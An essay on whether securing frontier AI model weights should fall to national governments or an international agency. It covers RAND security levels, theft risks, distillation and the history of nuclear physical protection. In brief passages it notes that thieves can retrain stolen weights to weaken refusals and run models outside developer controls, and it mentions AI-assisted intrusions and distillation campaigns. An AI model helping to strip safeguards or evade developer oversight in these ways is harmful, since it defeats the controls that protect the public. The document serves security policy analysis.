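# Protecting frontier AI model weights: national duty or international function

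## What model weights are and what protecting them involves

A trained AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights. During training, a developer passes huge quantities of text and other data through a network of simple calculations, and an algorithm adjusts the weights little by little until the network gives useful output. The finished weights are stored in a file, which runs to terabytes for the most advanced models, known as frontier models. Anyone with the file, suitable chips and a modest amount of supporting code can run the model. Companies and their national governments guard these files today. It is an open question whether an international agency should take over part of that work, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took over part of the control of nuclear energy. The answer depends a good deal on what the work involves.

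Model weights are worth stealing because nearly all the expense comes before they exist. RAND (2024), the American research organisation that supplied most of the field's vocabulary, cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the layout of the network, but that is harder to keep secret than the weights and may be possible to infer from them.

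Customers ordinarily reach a model through the developer's servers, where the developer can refuse requests, log them and close accounts. Anyone who holds a stolen copy can run it without these controls and can retrain it to weaken its learned refusals.

Copying model weights leaves the original in place, so the developer has to catch the copying as it happens or find traces of it later. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced, persistent attackers last for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts its team interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. No one can recall a file once it is out. RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The press accounts it cites concern a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French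 company Mistral in January 2024.

Nuclear material differs in these respects. Plutonium and enriched uranium have mass, so an operator can weigh them, keep a ledger and notice a shortfall. Police can end a theft of nuclear material by seizing what was stolen, but seizing a hard drive full of weights may not end the theft because other drives could hold the same file. Terabytes of weights take time to move, and a defender can cap the rate at which data leave the machines that store them, though RAND's experts disagreed sharply about whether such caps work. Since stolen weights can't be recovered the way nuclear material can, nearly all other protection has to come before the theft.

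People can misuse or imitate a model without stealing its weights. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that contractors at outside data-labelling firms had obtained an access key and were using Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, outside their assigned work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, nobody took weights, and Anthropic closed the route the same day. A developer cannot cut off access to stolen weights in this way. Competitors can also imitate a model by training their own on its answers, which is called distillation. The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) report in a joint advisory that six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, distilled American models by drawing billions of tokens from them over millions of requests.

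### Attackers and security levels

For its 2024 framework, RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, and listed 38 attack vectors in nine categories. They range from unpatched software and stolen passwords to compromised suppliers, bribed staff and armed break-ins, and attackers have used the vast majority of them in real operations. Strong defenses in one category do not make up for weak defenses in another, since excellent software will not help against an engineer who takes a bribe. Weight security therefore covers buildings, personnel and supply chains as well as computer networks.

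The framework then sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each class has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), restates the definitions as follows.

| Attacker class | Rough scale of one operation | Matching level |
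|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 likely thwarts them |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 likely thwarts most of them |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | SL3 likely thwarts them |
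| OC4: standard operations by leading state services | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | SL4 likely thwarts most of them |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, years, up to $1 billion, with infrastructure built over decades | SL5 could plausibly thwart most of them |

The burden on the developer grows quickly from one level to the next. SL2 mostly means applying good practice everywhere, with weights kept on servers and off laptops, guards controlling the data centre, and outsiders reviewing the security. At SL3 the developer gives fewer people access and makes everyone who works with the weights use software that hinders copying. At SL4 the developer no longer trusts ordinary software and general-purpose hardware at critical points, so it moves the key controls into specialised hardware. At SL5 it keeps the weights,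 except those in production use, on a completely isolated network behind eight independent layers of security, compared with four at SL4 and two at SL3. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and expected that reaching it would require help from the national security community. An SL5 Standard followed in 2026.

RAND offered the lists of measures as guidance, not as a complete standard or a compliance regime. That caution was reasonable, because its experts agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed fundamentally about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Companies have nonetheless adopted the scale as a reference. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that Google DeepMind's safety framework ties its security controls to SL2, SL3 and SL4 without specifying the measures,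 because the company expects them to "evolve substantially". Such a commitment specifies which attackers to keep out but lets the company decide how. According to the newsletter ailabwatch, DeepMind recommends roughly SL4 once humans are basically out of the loop in AI research, and roughly SL3 just before that point.

### Where the leading developers stand

In the newest ratings, reported on 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The newspaper's evidence, relayed in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), indicates that the two companies can keep out criminal groups but cannot reliably stop hackers working for a government. Brianna Rosen, who formerly worked for the White House National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, told the newspaper that they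 "are not even fully at Rand SL-3".

The ratings rest on two unnamed people and one named expert, and Reuters could not independently confirm the story. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair complaint about method, but the company's own account is consistent with the ratings. Faisal reports that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put sophisticated insiders, and state attackers using chains of previously unknown software flaws, "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and added that no frontier developer meets that standard. The newsletter attacksurfaceai, in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, also places frontier companies broadly at SL3. The leading American developers probably do not yet meet SL4. It is harder to say whether they fully meet SL3, and outsiders will struggle to find out until someone independent can inspect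 the companies' systems.

*OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports Rosen's view that closing the gap would require the companies to isolate systems from outside networks, tighten control of suppliers and restrict what employees can see, all of which could slow model development. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more". The labs are making some effort themselves, and *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes them recruiting from the intelligence services.

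AI is making the size of an attacking team a less reliable guide to its capability, although RAND's classes measure an operation by comparison with a number of skilled people working for a certain time. Anthropic (2026), in a threat report on misuse of its models between December 2025 and August 2026, concluded that adversaries can operate faster and across a broader surface with fewer resources. In September 2026, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) described how three researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, broke into OpenAI with the help of Claude. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) points out that they did so under a bug-hunting programme, so the attack served the defender. Breaking into a company's systems also falls short of stealing its weights, but the team was far smaller than the ten professionals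 of OC3.

States have the same tools. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) says US officials suspect that hackers tied to China entered systems at several US agencies using Artex, a tool that automates attacks and lets users target several organisations at once. Restricting the strongest hacking models may not help much. Some researchers told Fortune (2026) that smaller, cheaper and openly available models may already do much of what Mythos can.

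Automation also helps attackers by making attempts easier to repeat. RAND scored the chance that a single operation succeeds, and warned that many attempts raise the chance that at least one does. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then *n* attempts produce at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a 2 per cent chance each, 50 attempts give about 64 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, since a defender learns from the failures, but easy repetition still favours the attacker. SL3 is defined by which attackers a developer can stop, and RAND's list was a 2024 estimate of the measures needed to stop them. A developer that installed every SL3 measure on that list may therefore no longer be at SL3.

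A developer's methods are even harder to contain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied what they call algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper to build. Weights can be kept on a few guarded servers, but these insights are spread across code, documents, chat messages and researchers' memories, and some of the most valuable are short enough to leak in a conversation at a party. A thief needs chips, data and engineers to use a stolen insight, but can then apply it to many models. Any national or international arrangement that protects only weights would leave these insights unprotected.

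### Safety, security and treaty verification

Model safety, security against theft and compliance with international promises require different evidence, though public debate tends to conflate them. Whether a model is safe to use depends on how it behaves, and an evaluator can learn a lot about that by questioning it. How easily an outsider can steal it depends on networks, locks, suppliers and staff, largely regardless of whether the model is harmful. Whether a state is keeping a promise, such as a treaty limit on training, depends on what the state and its companies are doing with their computers. A government could guard its weights very well while breaking such a treaty, or comply fully and still have its best model stolen. In the nuclear field, IAEA safeguards check that a state is not diverting material to weapons, but do not test how well it guards that material.

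Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* treats security, which it defines as preventing theft, sabotage and manipulation of models, separately from dangerous use and the models' own conduct. But Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for legislation, lists the unauthorised removal of weights as a "Critical Safety Incident". Combining security with safety makes sense in a law about reporting accidents, since a stolen model can cause the same harm as a misused one. It is less helpful in designing an agency, because a body that is good at testing models may have nobody who can inspect a data centre. The question of theft does not arise for open-weight models, which RUSI (2026), the British defence think tank, defines as those whose weights anyone may download.

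### Setting, reviewing and enforcing

Security oversight involves separate jobs. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examined seven American regimes that make firms in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care adopt security standards. It found that, besides leadership and institutional capacity, each regime relies on security requirements, verification of compliance, and enforcement. Where one of these was weak, fewer firms complied and security gaps were more common.

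The same division applies to an international body. *Setting* means writing the standard, which can prescribe measures (two people must approve every access) or outcomes (an OC4 operation should fail). *Reviewing* means checking whether a developer meets the standard, through audits, inspections, incident reports or hired attackers who test the defences. *Enforcing* means imposing consequences if the developer does not, such as a corrective plan, fines, loss of a government contract or an order to suspend operations.

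Mitch and colleagues also compared compulsory and voluntary security regimes for AI. They rated government-enforced standards high on security and likely compliance, but expected them to burden the industry most. They rated industry certification medium-low on both security and compliance, because firms could opt out and the standard might have to be lenient to attract them. They rated self-regulation with government help lowest on security and expected it to burden firms least. These are informed judgements about regimes that do not yet exist, and they assume a single national government with the power to legislate, a power no international body has.

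An international body's powers depend on its type. An advisory body publishes guidance that no one has to follow, and sends experts where a state or company invites them. A regional regulator such as the European Commission applies binding law within its member states and can fine a foreign company that wants to sell there, though it may have no right to enter that company's data centre abroad. A global agency rests on a treaty among states from every region and has only the powers that the treaty grants, so it may inspect on one subject and only advise on another. The work can also be divided, with an international body writing the standard, national inspectors reviewing each site and national courts imposing the penalties.

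## Arguments for national and for international responsibility

There is a good case for giving an international body one of these jobs only if national governments would do it badly alone. They might, because the country that guards a model bears only part of the harm from its theft, and a thief can go after the least protected copy anywhere in the world. But the most dangerous thieves work for states, and stopping them takes the powers of another state.

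### Harm that crosses borders

Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an externality, and they expect people to spend too little on preventing it. Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's security levels, applies this idea to AI companies in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, pointing out that a company feels only a fraction of the harm when someone compromises its systems. If a foreign service plants a backdoor for use in a future war, the company's profits do not suffer in peacetime. Competition adds to the problem, since a company that spends heavily on security loses ground to rivals that do not. Mitch and colleagues add that former employees of frontier developers have described a lax attitude to safety and security, driven by a wish not to slow down.

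The argument for international responsibility extends this reasoning from companies to states. Someone who steals a model from a company in California can use it against a bank in Brazil, even though the Brazilian government had no say in how well the company protected it.

A hypothetical example shows how the gap arises. Suppose a security measure costs $50 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of theft by one percentage point. If a theft would cost the company $500 million, the measure saves it an average of $5 million a year, so the company does not buy it. If a theft would cost the company's whole country $4 billion, the measure saves the country $40 million a year, so the government does not require it either. If a theft would cost the world $10 billion, the measure saves the world $100 million a year, twice its price, but no one with the power to order it has enough reason to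 do so.

The argument depends on how much of the harm falls abroad. If the home country bore $6 billion of the $10 billion in harm, the measure would save it $60 million, and its government should order the measure without prompting. The United States may well be in that position for many measures, because it has so much to lose from the theft of an American model. The share of harm that falls abroad is probably larger for a small country that hosts a data centre holding a foreign company's weights.

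Competition between states is a further reason for common rules, even for a state that bears all the harm when its models are stolen. Moriarty (2026) reports in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* that David Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months and warned that overregulation could lose it. Mitch and colleagues similarly worry that strict American security requirements could help Chinese developers who do not face similar ones. A standard that bound both countries would remove the disadvantage, but it would require some form of review, because each government would want to know that the other's companies were complying.

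### The weakest holder

A thief needs to steal only one copy of a model's weights. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk published on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of the F-35 fighter. The United States had spent more than $50 billion on the fighter's intellectual property, and China stole many of the plans, partly by targeting less secure companies among the many that worked on the project.

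The calculation for repeated attempts on one company carries over to several companies, each with its own yearly chance of theft, *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on. If ten companies hold comparable models and the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*₁₀).

| Illustrative yearly risk at each holder | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|
| All ten at 5% | 40% |
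| Nine at 1%, one at 20% | 27% |
| Nine at zero, one at 20% | 20% |
| Nine at 1%, one at 5% | 13% |
| All ten at 1% | 10% |

If nine companies each cut their risk of theft from 5 per cent to 1 per cent but a tenth stays at 20 per cent, the chance of at least one theft is still 27 per cent. Perfect security at the nine would only lower it to 20 per cent. With the nine at 1 per cent, cutting the tenth company's risk to 5 per cent would lower it to about 13 per cent. This may well be cheaper too, because a badly protected company has usually not yet taken the easy steps.

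The weakest holder matters mainly because it has so much risk to remove. Removing one percentage point there lowers the total risk only somewhat more than removing one elsewhere. With nine holders at 1 per cent each and one at 20 per cent, taking a point off the weakest lowers the total by about 0.91 points, compared with about 0.74 for any of the others.

The calculation assumes that thefts are independent, but companies share cloud providers, chips and open-source software, so one flaw can expose several of them at once. If each company's own risk stays the same, this correlation lowers the chance of at least one theft but raises the chance of losing many models together. In the extreme case, ten companies with one model each face a 5 per cent risk and are always breached together, so there is a 5 per cent chance that all ten models are stolen and otherwise none are.

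It also treats each company's risk as fixed, although thieves choose their targets. If nine companies improve their security, some attackers will turn to the tenth, and its risk will rise above 20 per cent. That strengthens the case for a common minimum. The assumption that all ten models are equally worth stealing makes the case look stronger than it is, because the least secure companies may also have the least capable models.

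Only a handful of companies, nearly all of them in the United States and China, hold frontier weights. Even so, one weak company can keep the overall risk high. If four companies each have a 1 per cent chance of theft and a fifth has a 20 per cent chance, the chance of at least one theft is 23 per cent. Bringing the fifth company down to 1 per cent would cut the total to about 5 per cent. If that company is American, Congress can require it to improve. If it is Chinese, the United States has to negotiate with China, but the two governments can make an agreement without creating a world agency. In 2026 the think tank IFP recommended that the United States use its existing AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines and prepare verification measures. The recommendation addressed the risk from rapid, automated AI research, but the same dialogue could also cover theft.

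An international body with wider membership would become more useful as copies of the weights spread. A company that serves customers from data centres in several countries may keep weights in all of them, and each host government then has some responsibility for protecting them, even if it has no frontier company of its own.

### What states can do that companies and agencies cannot

The case for national responsibility rests on the nature of the attackers. A commentary in War on the Rocks (2025) compares AI labs to private nuclear facilities or bioweapons labs, and argues that companies cannot reasonably defend themselves against a determined state. Lohn (2026), in testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, described cyber operations as "one tool among many" for acquiring American technology. China's other methods include buying compiled data from vendors and intercepting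 data in transit around the world. A company that monitors only its own network will miss much of this activity.

Governments can offer companies intelligence about who is targeting them and how. Mitch and colleagues, who interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, suggest that an agency could give security clearances to selected company employees or write a "tearline", a declassified summary that warns of a threat without revealing the source. One industry interviewee complained that the government shares too many technical details that companies can find for themselves, and too few judgements about which states are targeting them and how hard those states are trying.

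Government teams can also run tests of defences that private firms cannot easily copy. Some use classified intelligence to imitate the methods of Chinese and Russian hackers, and they can run longer tests. The US cybersecurity agency CISA spent eight months on one test of a federal agency, while Mitch and colleagues found that commercial tests typically last two or three months. Nevo proposes quarterly exercises in which the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems by exploiting unknown software flaws, physically breaking in and deceiving staff.

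Checks on employees are even harder to do without a state. A company can call an applicant's previous employer, but it cannot search intelligence files for links to a foreign service. The American government has done similar checks for other industries. When chemical plants had to screen people against a federal terrorism database, the programme found at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism who were seeking access. For AI companies, Mitch and colleagues consider full security clearances, narrower background checks, and a simple pass-or-fail search of government databases. Full clearances would exclude the many researchers who are not US citizens. The narrower checks could include them but would need new legal authority.

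The highest levels of security may also cost more than a company will pay. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars, and suggests that the government own them and run them in partnership with industry, much as it does its national laboratories. The proposal starts with small prototypes that can run models but not train them. Nevo wants the tools ready in advance so that the country could raise its security quickly if a model turned out to matter for national defence. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reach a similar view about research methods, and say that protecting them from the most capable states could take isolated facilities, intensive vetting and years of preparation.

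No international agency runs a spy service, issues clearances or arrests people for espionage, and states are unlikely to give one those powers. This is a strong reason for national governments to handle defence against foreign intelligence services, but a much weaker reason for them to handle defence against less capable attackers or to write the standard, since neither task requires secret files.

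A government can also have the necessary powers but lack the staff to use them. Mitch and colleagues list a backlog in clearance investigations, shortages in military testing teams, and cuts to CISA's testers in early 2025. By June 2026, according to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, CISA had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director. Most countries have no equivalent of the NSA. A small state with a large data centre may need help from an ally, the developer or an international body to protect it.

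### The potential thief as a member

The hardest objection to a global agency is that its members would be helping to run a body that protects model weights their own spies want to steal. RAND designed security levels SL4 and SL5 to stop the leading intelligence services. A global agency would need the countries those services belong to, above all China and the United States, because they also have most of the frontier AI companies. Americans usually raise this objection about China, but China has as much reason to distrust American officials.

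The damage a hostile member could do depends on the agency's job. The member would learn little from helping to set a standard, since RAND published its list of measures years ago. But it could hold out for weak rules, or for rules that don't cover the methods its own intelligence services use. Reviewing companies' defences is riskier because an attacker could use an accurate report to decide where to start, so secrecy would limit any inspection. If the agency could enforce its rules, a member could shield its own companies from penalties and press for a rival's companies to be suspended.

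Supporters can answer in part that rival states share some enemies. The United States and China would both be in danger if terrorists acquired a model that could help them make a biological weapon, and neither gains from letting criminal gangs steal one. An agency could therefore concentrate on amateurs, criminals and ordinary insiders, the attackers that SL1 to SL3 address, and leave national governments to defend against other states. The leading American companies would gain little because they are already at or near SL3. The benefit would come from bringing weaker holders up to that level, and in the worked example these holders account for most of the avoidable risk.

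Another answer is to exclude the countries most likely to steal model weights. Zelikow (2024) calls for a defensive agenda designed for a coalition, not only for American national security. Allies already share intelligence, and could share threat warnings and testing methods with less fear of theft. But a coalition without China could not bind Chinese companies, so American companies would still worry about accepting rules that their main rivals escape. An agency must therefore either accept the risk of spying by including China or give up on a common rule for the two leading countries.

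### What governments do now

The United States has so far relied mostly on voluntary help. Its *AI Action Plan* (2025) plays down regulation. According to Mitch and colleagues, the plan proposes a centre where AI companies and government can share information about threats, and gives more priority to collecting intelligence on AI risks.

In June 2026 President Trump followed it with an executive order and a national security memorandum, NSPM-11. The order created a voluntary review of advanced models before release, as the law-firm newsletter WSGR Data Advisor explains. The memorandum has more to do with theft. According to Horizon, it directs the NSA's AI Security Center to form voluntary partnerships with companies. These could include joint attack exercises, help vetting staff, shared security research and work on hardening data centres. The memorandum also gives the Department of Energy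 a role in planning new high-security computing facilities.

*After Mythos*, a memo by Rosen and Covino for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends extending NSA partnerships beyond developers to the data centres and other infrastructure that hold frontier weights. This is sensible because a thief can take a copy from any of them. The memo also recommends that federal agencies speed up technical standards for high-security AI data centres and test the cost of strict security by running models in a small, secure pilot facility. These measures would also be largely voluntary.

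Others want obligations. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (30 November 2026) that Washington must treat the security of frontier labs "as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision". *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a proposal from the same month, would have federal agencies define hazard levels for AI and match safeguards to each, as the Department of Energy does for nuclear facilities. Independent examiners would work inside the companies. The proposal is modelled on domestic US nuclear regulation, and its standards, examiners and penalties would all be national.

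Mitch and colleagues described in more detail what compulsory rules might look like. Under an act of Congress, a new institute in the Commerce Department would inspect developers of high-risk models. Fines might start at $100,000 for late reports or gaps in documentation and at $10 million for systemic failures, with further daily penalties until the company fixed the problem and a cap tied to its revenue. Under another option, the government would use its power as a customer to require that a company reach the equivalent of SL5 if its model handled Secret or Top Secret data, and SL4 if it handled less sensitive national security data. If the leading companies are indeed below SL4, none of them could meet either requirement today.

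### The June 2026 export controls

The American government has also shown that it can use the law to compel an AI developer to act. Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI…* that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Horizon describes the measure as a restriction on foreign access, but Rasser (2026) notes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days.

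The episode concerned who could use the models and did not make their weights harder to steal, but it still matters to the choice between national and international control. The Commerce Department had previously aimed its AI export controls mainly at chips and chipmaking equipment. This time it applied them to a model, and took a company's best products off the market without a new law or another government's consent. No existing international body could have done that. Customers abroad also lost a service, although their governments had no part in the decision.

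Conner calls the resulting arrangement a de facto licensing system. The administration has not published the framework behind it, and Conner considers it an open question whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, an international reviewer would need American permission to access a model. Access to the computers and buildings that protect the weights might be handled separately, but a government this cautious about models is unlikely to grant it readily.

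Another objection to national control, raised in the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), is that export controls and restricted releases may concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies. Leicht's *Locked Down* describes American officials moving to limit frontier models to trusted partners and to shift AI policy towards the intelligence agencies. International rule-setting might reduce this concentration of power, but it would do so by giving other governments influence over American companies, which many people in Washington want to avoid.

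### British and Chinese practice

Britain relies more on guidance and criminal law. The government's January 2025 Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI is voluntary. The National Security Act 2023 makes it a crime to obtain trade secrets without authority for a foreign power. Britain also has an AI Security Institute, which mainly tests models. Rosen and Covino want the United States to share information, staff and evaluations with it. Under their proposal, two national bodies would cooperate closely without an agency above them.

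Much less is public about China. In February 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to visit the United States, for fear they would reveal confidential information. This advice protects know-how more than the weights themselves. Outsiders know little about how Chinese companies guard their unreleased weights. Many of the country's best-known models need no such protection after release, because their developers publish the weights.

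### Open-weight models and the value of delay

Securing a model's weights keeps its capabilities from others only until a model with published weights matches it. If that will happen soon, a theft does less harm anywhere, which somewhat weakens the case for both national and international responsibility.

Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that open-weight models usually trail the best American closed models but are catching up. Hedlin cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the gap in hacking skills is only four to seven months.

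Estimates of the AI gap between China and the United States, such as the seven to eight months in Rosen and Covino's memo, compare countries rather than open and closed models. All these figures are averages across tests, and an open model may catch up sooner in one dangerous skill than in another.

A thief's lead also depends on when the theft happens. Suppose a developer finishes a model, uses it internally for two months and then releases it, and an open-weight model matches it three months after that. Someone who steals the weights on the day the model is finished gets a five-month lead over people who wait for the open model. By release day the lead is down to three months, and three months later the stolen copy is worth little. A thief who stays inside the network and takes each new model as it appears can keep a lead indefinitely, so good security may deny the thief a few months' lead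 with each new model.

Unreleased models make security more valuable still, because published lag estimates compare only public models, and Rosen and Covino observe that internal models are often more capable. Some are also too dangerous to release widely at first. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* recounts how Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability, giving about 50 partners access so that they could strengthen their defences. Anyone who stole the weights then could have attacked systems before the partners repaired them. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* also singles out unreleased models for government help, which is likely to do the most good there.

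Delaying bad actors' access to advanced models helps only if defenders use the time to repair the systems those actors would attack. The Stimson Center is concerned that the effort to restrict access may draw money and attention away from those repairs. If open-weight models reach the same hacking ability within half a year, hospitals and power companies need to be ready by then, however well Anthropic guards its model weights.

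### Distillation

To distil a model, called the teacher, a developer sends it many questions, *x*, and stores each answer, *y*. The developer then adjusts the weights of its own model, the student, to make those answers more likely, usually by minimising the average of −log *q*(*y* | *x*), where *q*(*y* | *x*) is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's answer. The student gains much of the teacher's skill on the kinds of question asked but may do worse on subjects the questions did not cover.

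Isolated networks and guards do little against distillation, because the copier collects the model's answers through ordinary access. A developer has to catch it by checking who its customers are and looking for suspicious patterns of use. Unlike theft, distillation cannot reach a model that the developer keeps entirely to itself, because the copier has to query the model. It also takes millions of requests, which leave traces in the developer's logs.

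The United States treats distillation as a national security matter. NSPM-11 asks the NSA to help companies resist it. IAPS's *Scaling Securely* also cites a White House memorandum on distillation and a bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026, and concludes that gaps remain. An international agency would again face the membership problem, since the companies that US agencies accuse of distillation are Chinese.

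Stopping distillation and guarding weights support each other. If Chinese developers keep up partly by distilling American models, stopping them would lengthen the open-weight lag, which would make the guarded weights more valuable. Neither measure helps when a developer publishes a model's weights, because the developer then loses control of them, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

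An agreement between the United States and China to guard model weights would mostly burden American companies for as long as their Chinese rivals publish the weights of their best models. Hedlin notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* describes Chinese labs as the global default for such models. China would have more reason to want an agreement if its developers began to keep their strongest models closed.

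## Why nuclear physical protection stayed a national duty

Stolen plutonium, like stolen model weights, can do harm far from the country that failed to guard it. Governments have recognised this for decades but still leave the guarding to each state. IAEA inspectors count the uranium and plutonium in civilian plants, but they have no mandate to test the fences, guards and alarms that protect the material. The history of that division helps show how much of it would carry over to AI.

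### Counting material and guarding it

Counting nuclear material is part of the safeguards system. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), every member state without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities. In *Guarding Nuclear Reactors and Material From Terrorists and Thieves*, an article written soon after the September 2001 attacks, Bunn and Steinhausler note that the diplomats who drafted the treaty did not see nuclear terrorism as a significant threat.

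Physical protection guards against thieves, saboteurs and disgruntled employees, and safeguards do little to stop them. An inspector checking the accounts would eventually notice missing uranium, but by then the thief would be gone. States' own protection was often inadequate. In a 1997 survey of 19 countries with nuclear facilities, only 11 reported designing their physical protection to deal with terrorism.

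Safeguards bind a state because it has accepted them by treaty. The NPT does not put the same general duty on the five countries it recognises as nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France). So even the compulsory part of the nuclear regime places the lightest obligations on the United States and China, the two countries that an AI security agency would most need to inspect.

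### From the Baruch Plan to the 1980 Convention

The first proposals for governing nuclear energy would have made its protection largely international. The Baruch Plan, which the United States put to the United Nations in 1946, would have given an international organisation control of the raw materials and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, Hatz (2025) reports several of their explanations for why the plan failed, including Cold War tension, concern for sovereignty and a Soviet belief that the plan would cement American dominance.

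The IAEA's Statute, in force since July 1957, gave the agency a much smaller role. The agency was to promote peaceful nuclear energy and apply safeguards against military use, but it had no general power under the Statute to supervise how a state guards its own material.

The agency has had more influence through its advice. Its recommendations on physical protection, first developed in 1972, are now known by their document number, INFCIRC/225. In the preface to the second revision, the IAEA wrote that responsibility for protecting material within a state "rests entirely with the Government of that State", but acknowledged that other states could not be indifferent to the result. Later revisions kept the principle and expanded the advice. Bunn, Holgate and colleagues write in *IAEA Nuclear Security Recommendations (INFCIRC/225)* that the fifth revision, released in 2011, was the first to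 recommend protecting the digital systems on which physical protection depends. The IAEA held two meetings on a further revision in the spring of 2025.

IAEA membership does not oblige a state to follow the recommendations in INFCIRC/225. *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS 21* (2025), by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a research and advocacy group, says many national regulators follow their spirit but not their exact wording. This is especially common in advanced nuclear states, where regulators often specify the required result and let the operator choose the measures. The recommendations become binding when a state separately agrees to be bound by them. *Developments in the IAEA's Nuclear Security Series and Physical Protection Guidance Document* notes that some bilateral agreements require INFCIRC/225 to be followed for the material supplied under them.

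States adopted their first binding treaty on the subject, the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, in October 1979. It opened for signature in 1980 and took effect in 1987. The United States had proposed a draft covering material in domestic use, storage and transport as well as international shipments. According to Bunn and Steinhausler, important potential parties objected to the domestic rules, and the negotiators narrowed the protection requirements to international transport.

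Suppose a company shipped more than two kilograms of plutonium from England to Japan. If it stored the plutonium on the way, the Convention required a protected area, access only for people checked for trustworthiness, and guards in close contact with a response force. Those requirements no longer applied once the shipment reached its permanent store in Japan, even though the plutonium was just as useful for making a bomb.

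Article 6 of the Convention also allows a state to withhold information that would jeopardise its own security or the protection of its nuclear material (reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026).

### How the negotiators ruled out oversight

By the late 1990s there was a good case for extending the Convention to domestic nuclear material. The United States and the IAEA began to consider it in 1997, and in November 1999 the agency's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, convened a meeting of experts. The 139 reports of nuclear smuggling that the IAEA had recorded by September 1999 helped persuade them, according to Bunn and Steinhausler. The material in the cases the agency knew of seemed to have come from domestic use, storage or transport, and none of it from the international shipments that the treaty covered. The amount of peaceful material under safeguards had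 also grown sixfold since the 1970s. Experts from developing countries added that their legislatures were reluctant to pass laws or pay for protection that no treaty required.

In the late 1990s, the United States also pushed for international powers to verify and secure compliance, but many other states found these ideas unacceptable, according to Patricia Comella, a State Department official quoted in the Arms Control Association's *States Vow to Update Nuclear Materials Pact*.

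The experts agreed in May 2001 that a treaty amendment should cover domestic material and sabotage. Their report, which the IAEA's *Measures to Improve the Security of Nuclear Materials and Other Radioactive Materials* (2001) quotes, also named five subjects that the amendment "should clearly exclude":

- a requirement to report to the international community on how states implement physical protection
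- a peer review mechanism
- mandatory application of INFCIRC/225
- mandatory international oversight of physical protection
- nuclear material and facilities for military use

The experts excluded INFCIRC/225 and ruled out even a requirement to give its recommendations "due consideration", so a state would not have to show that it had thought about them.

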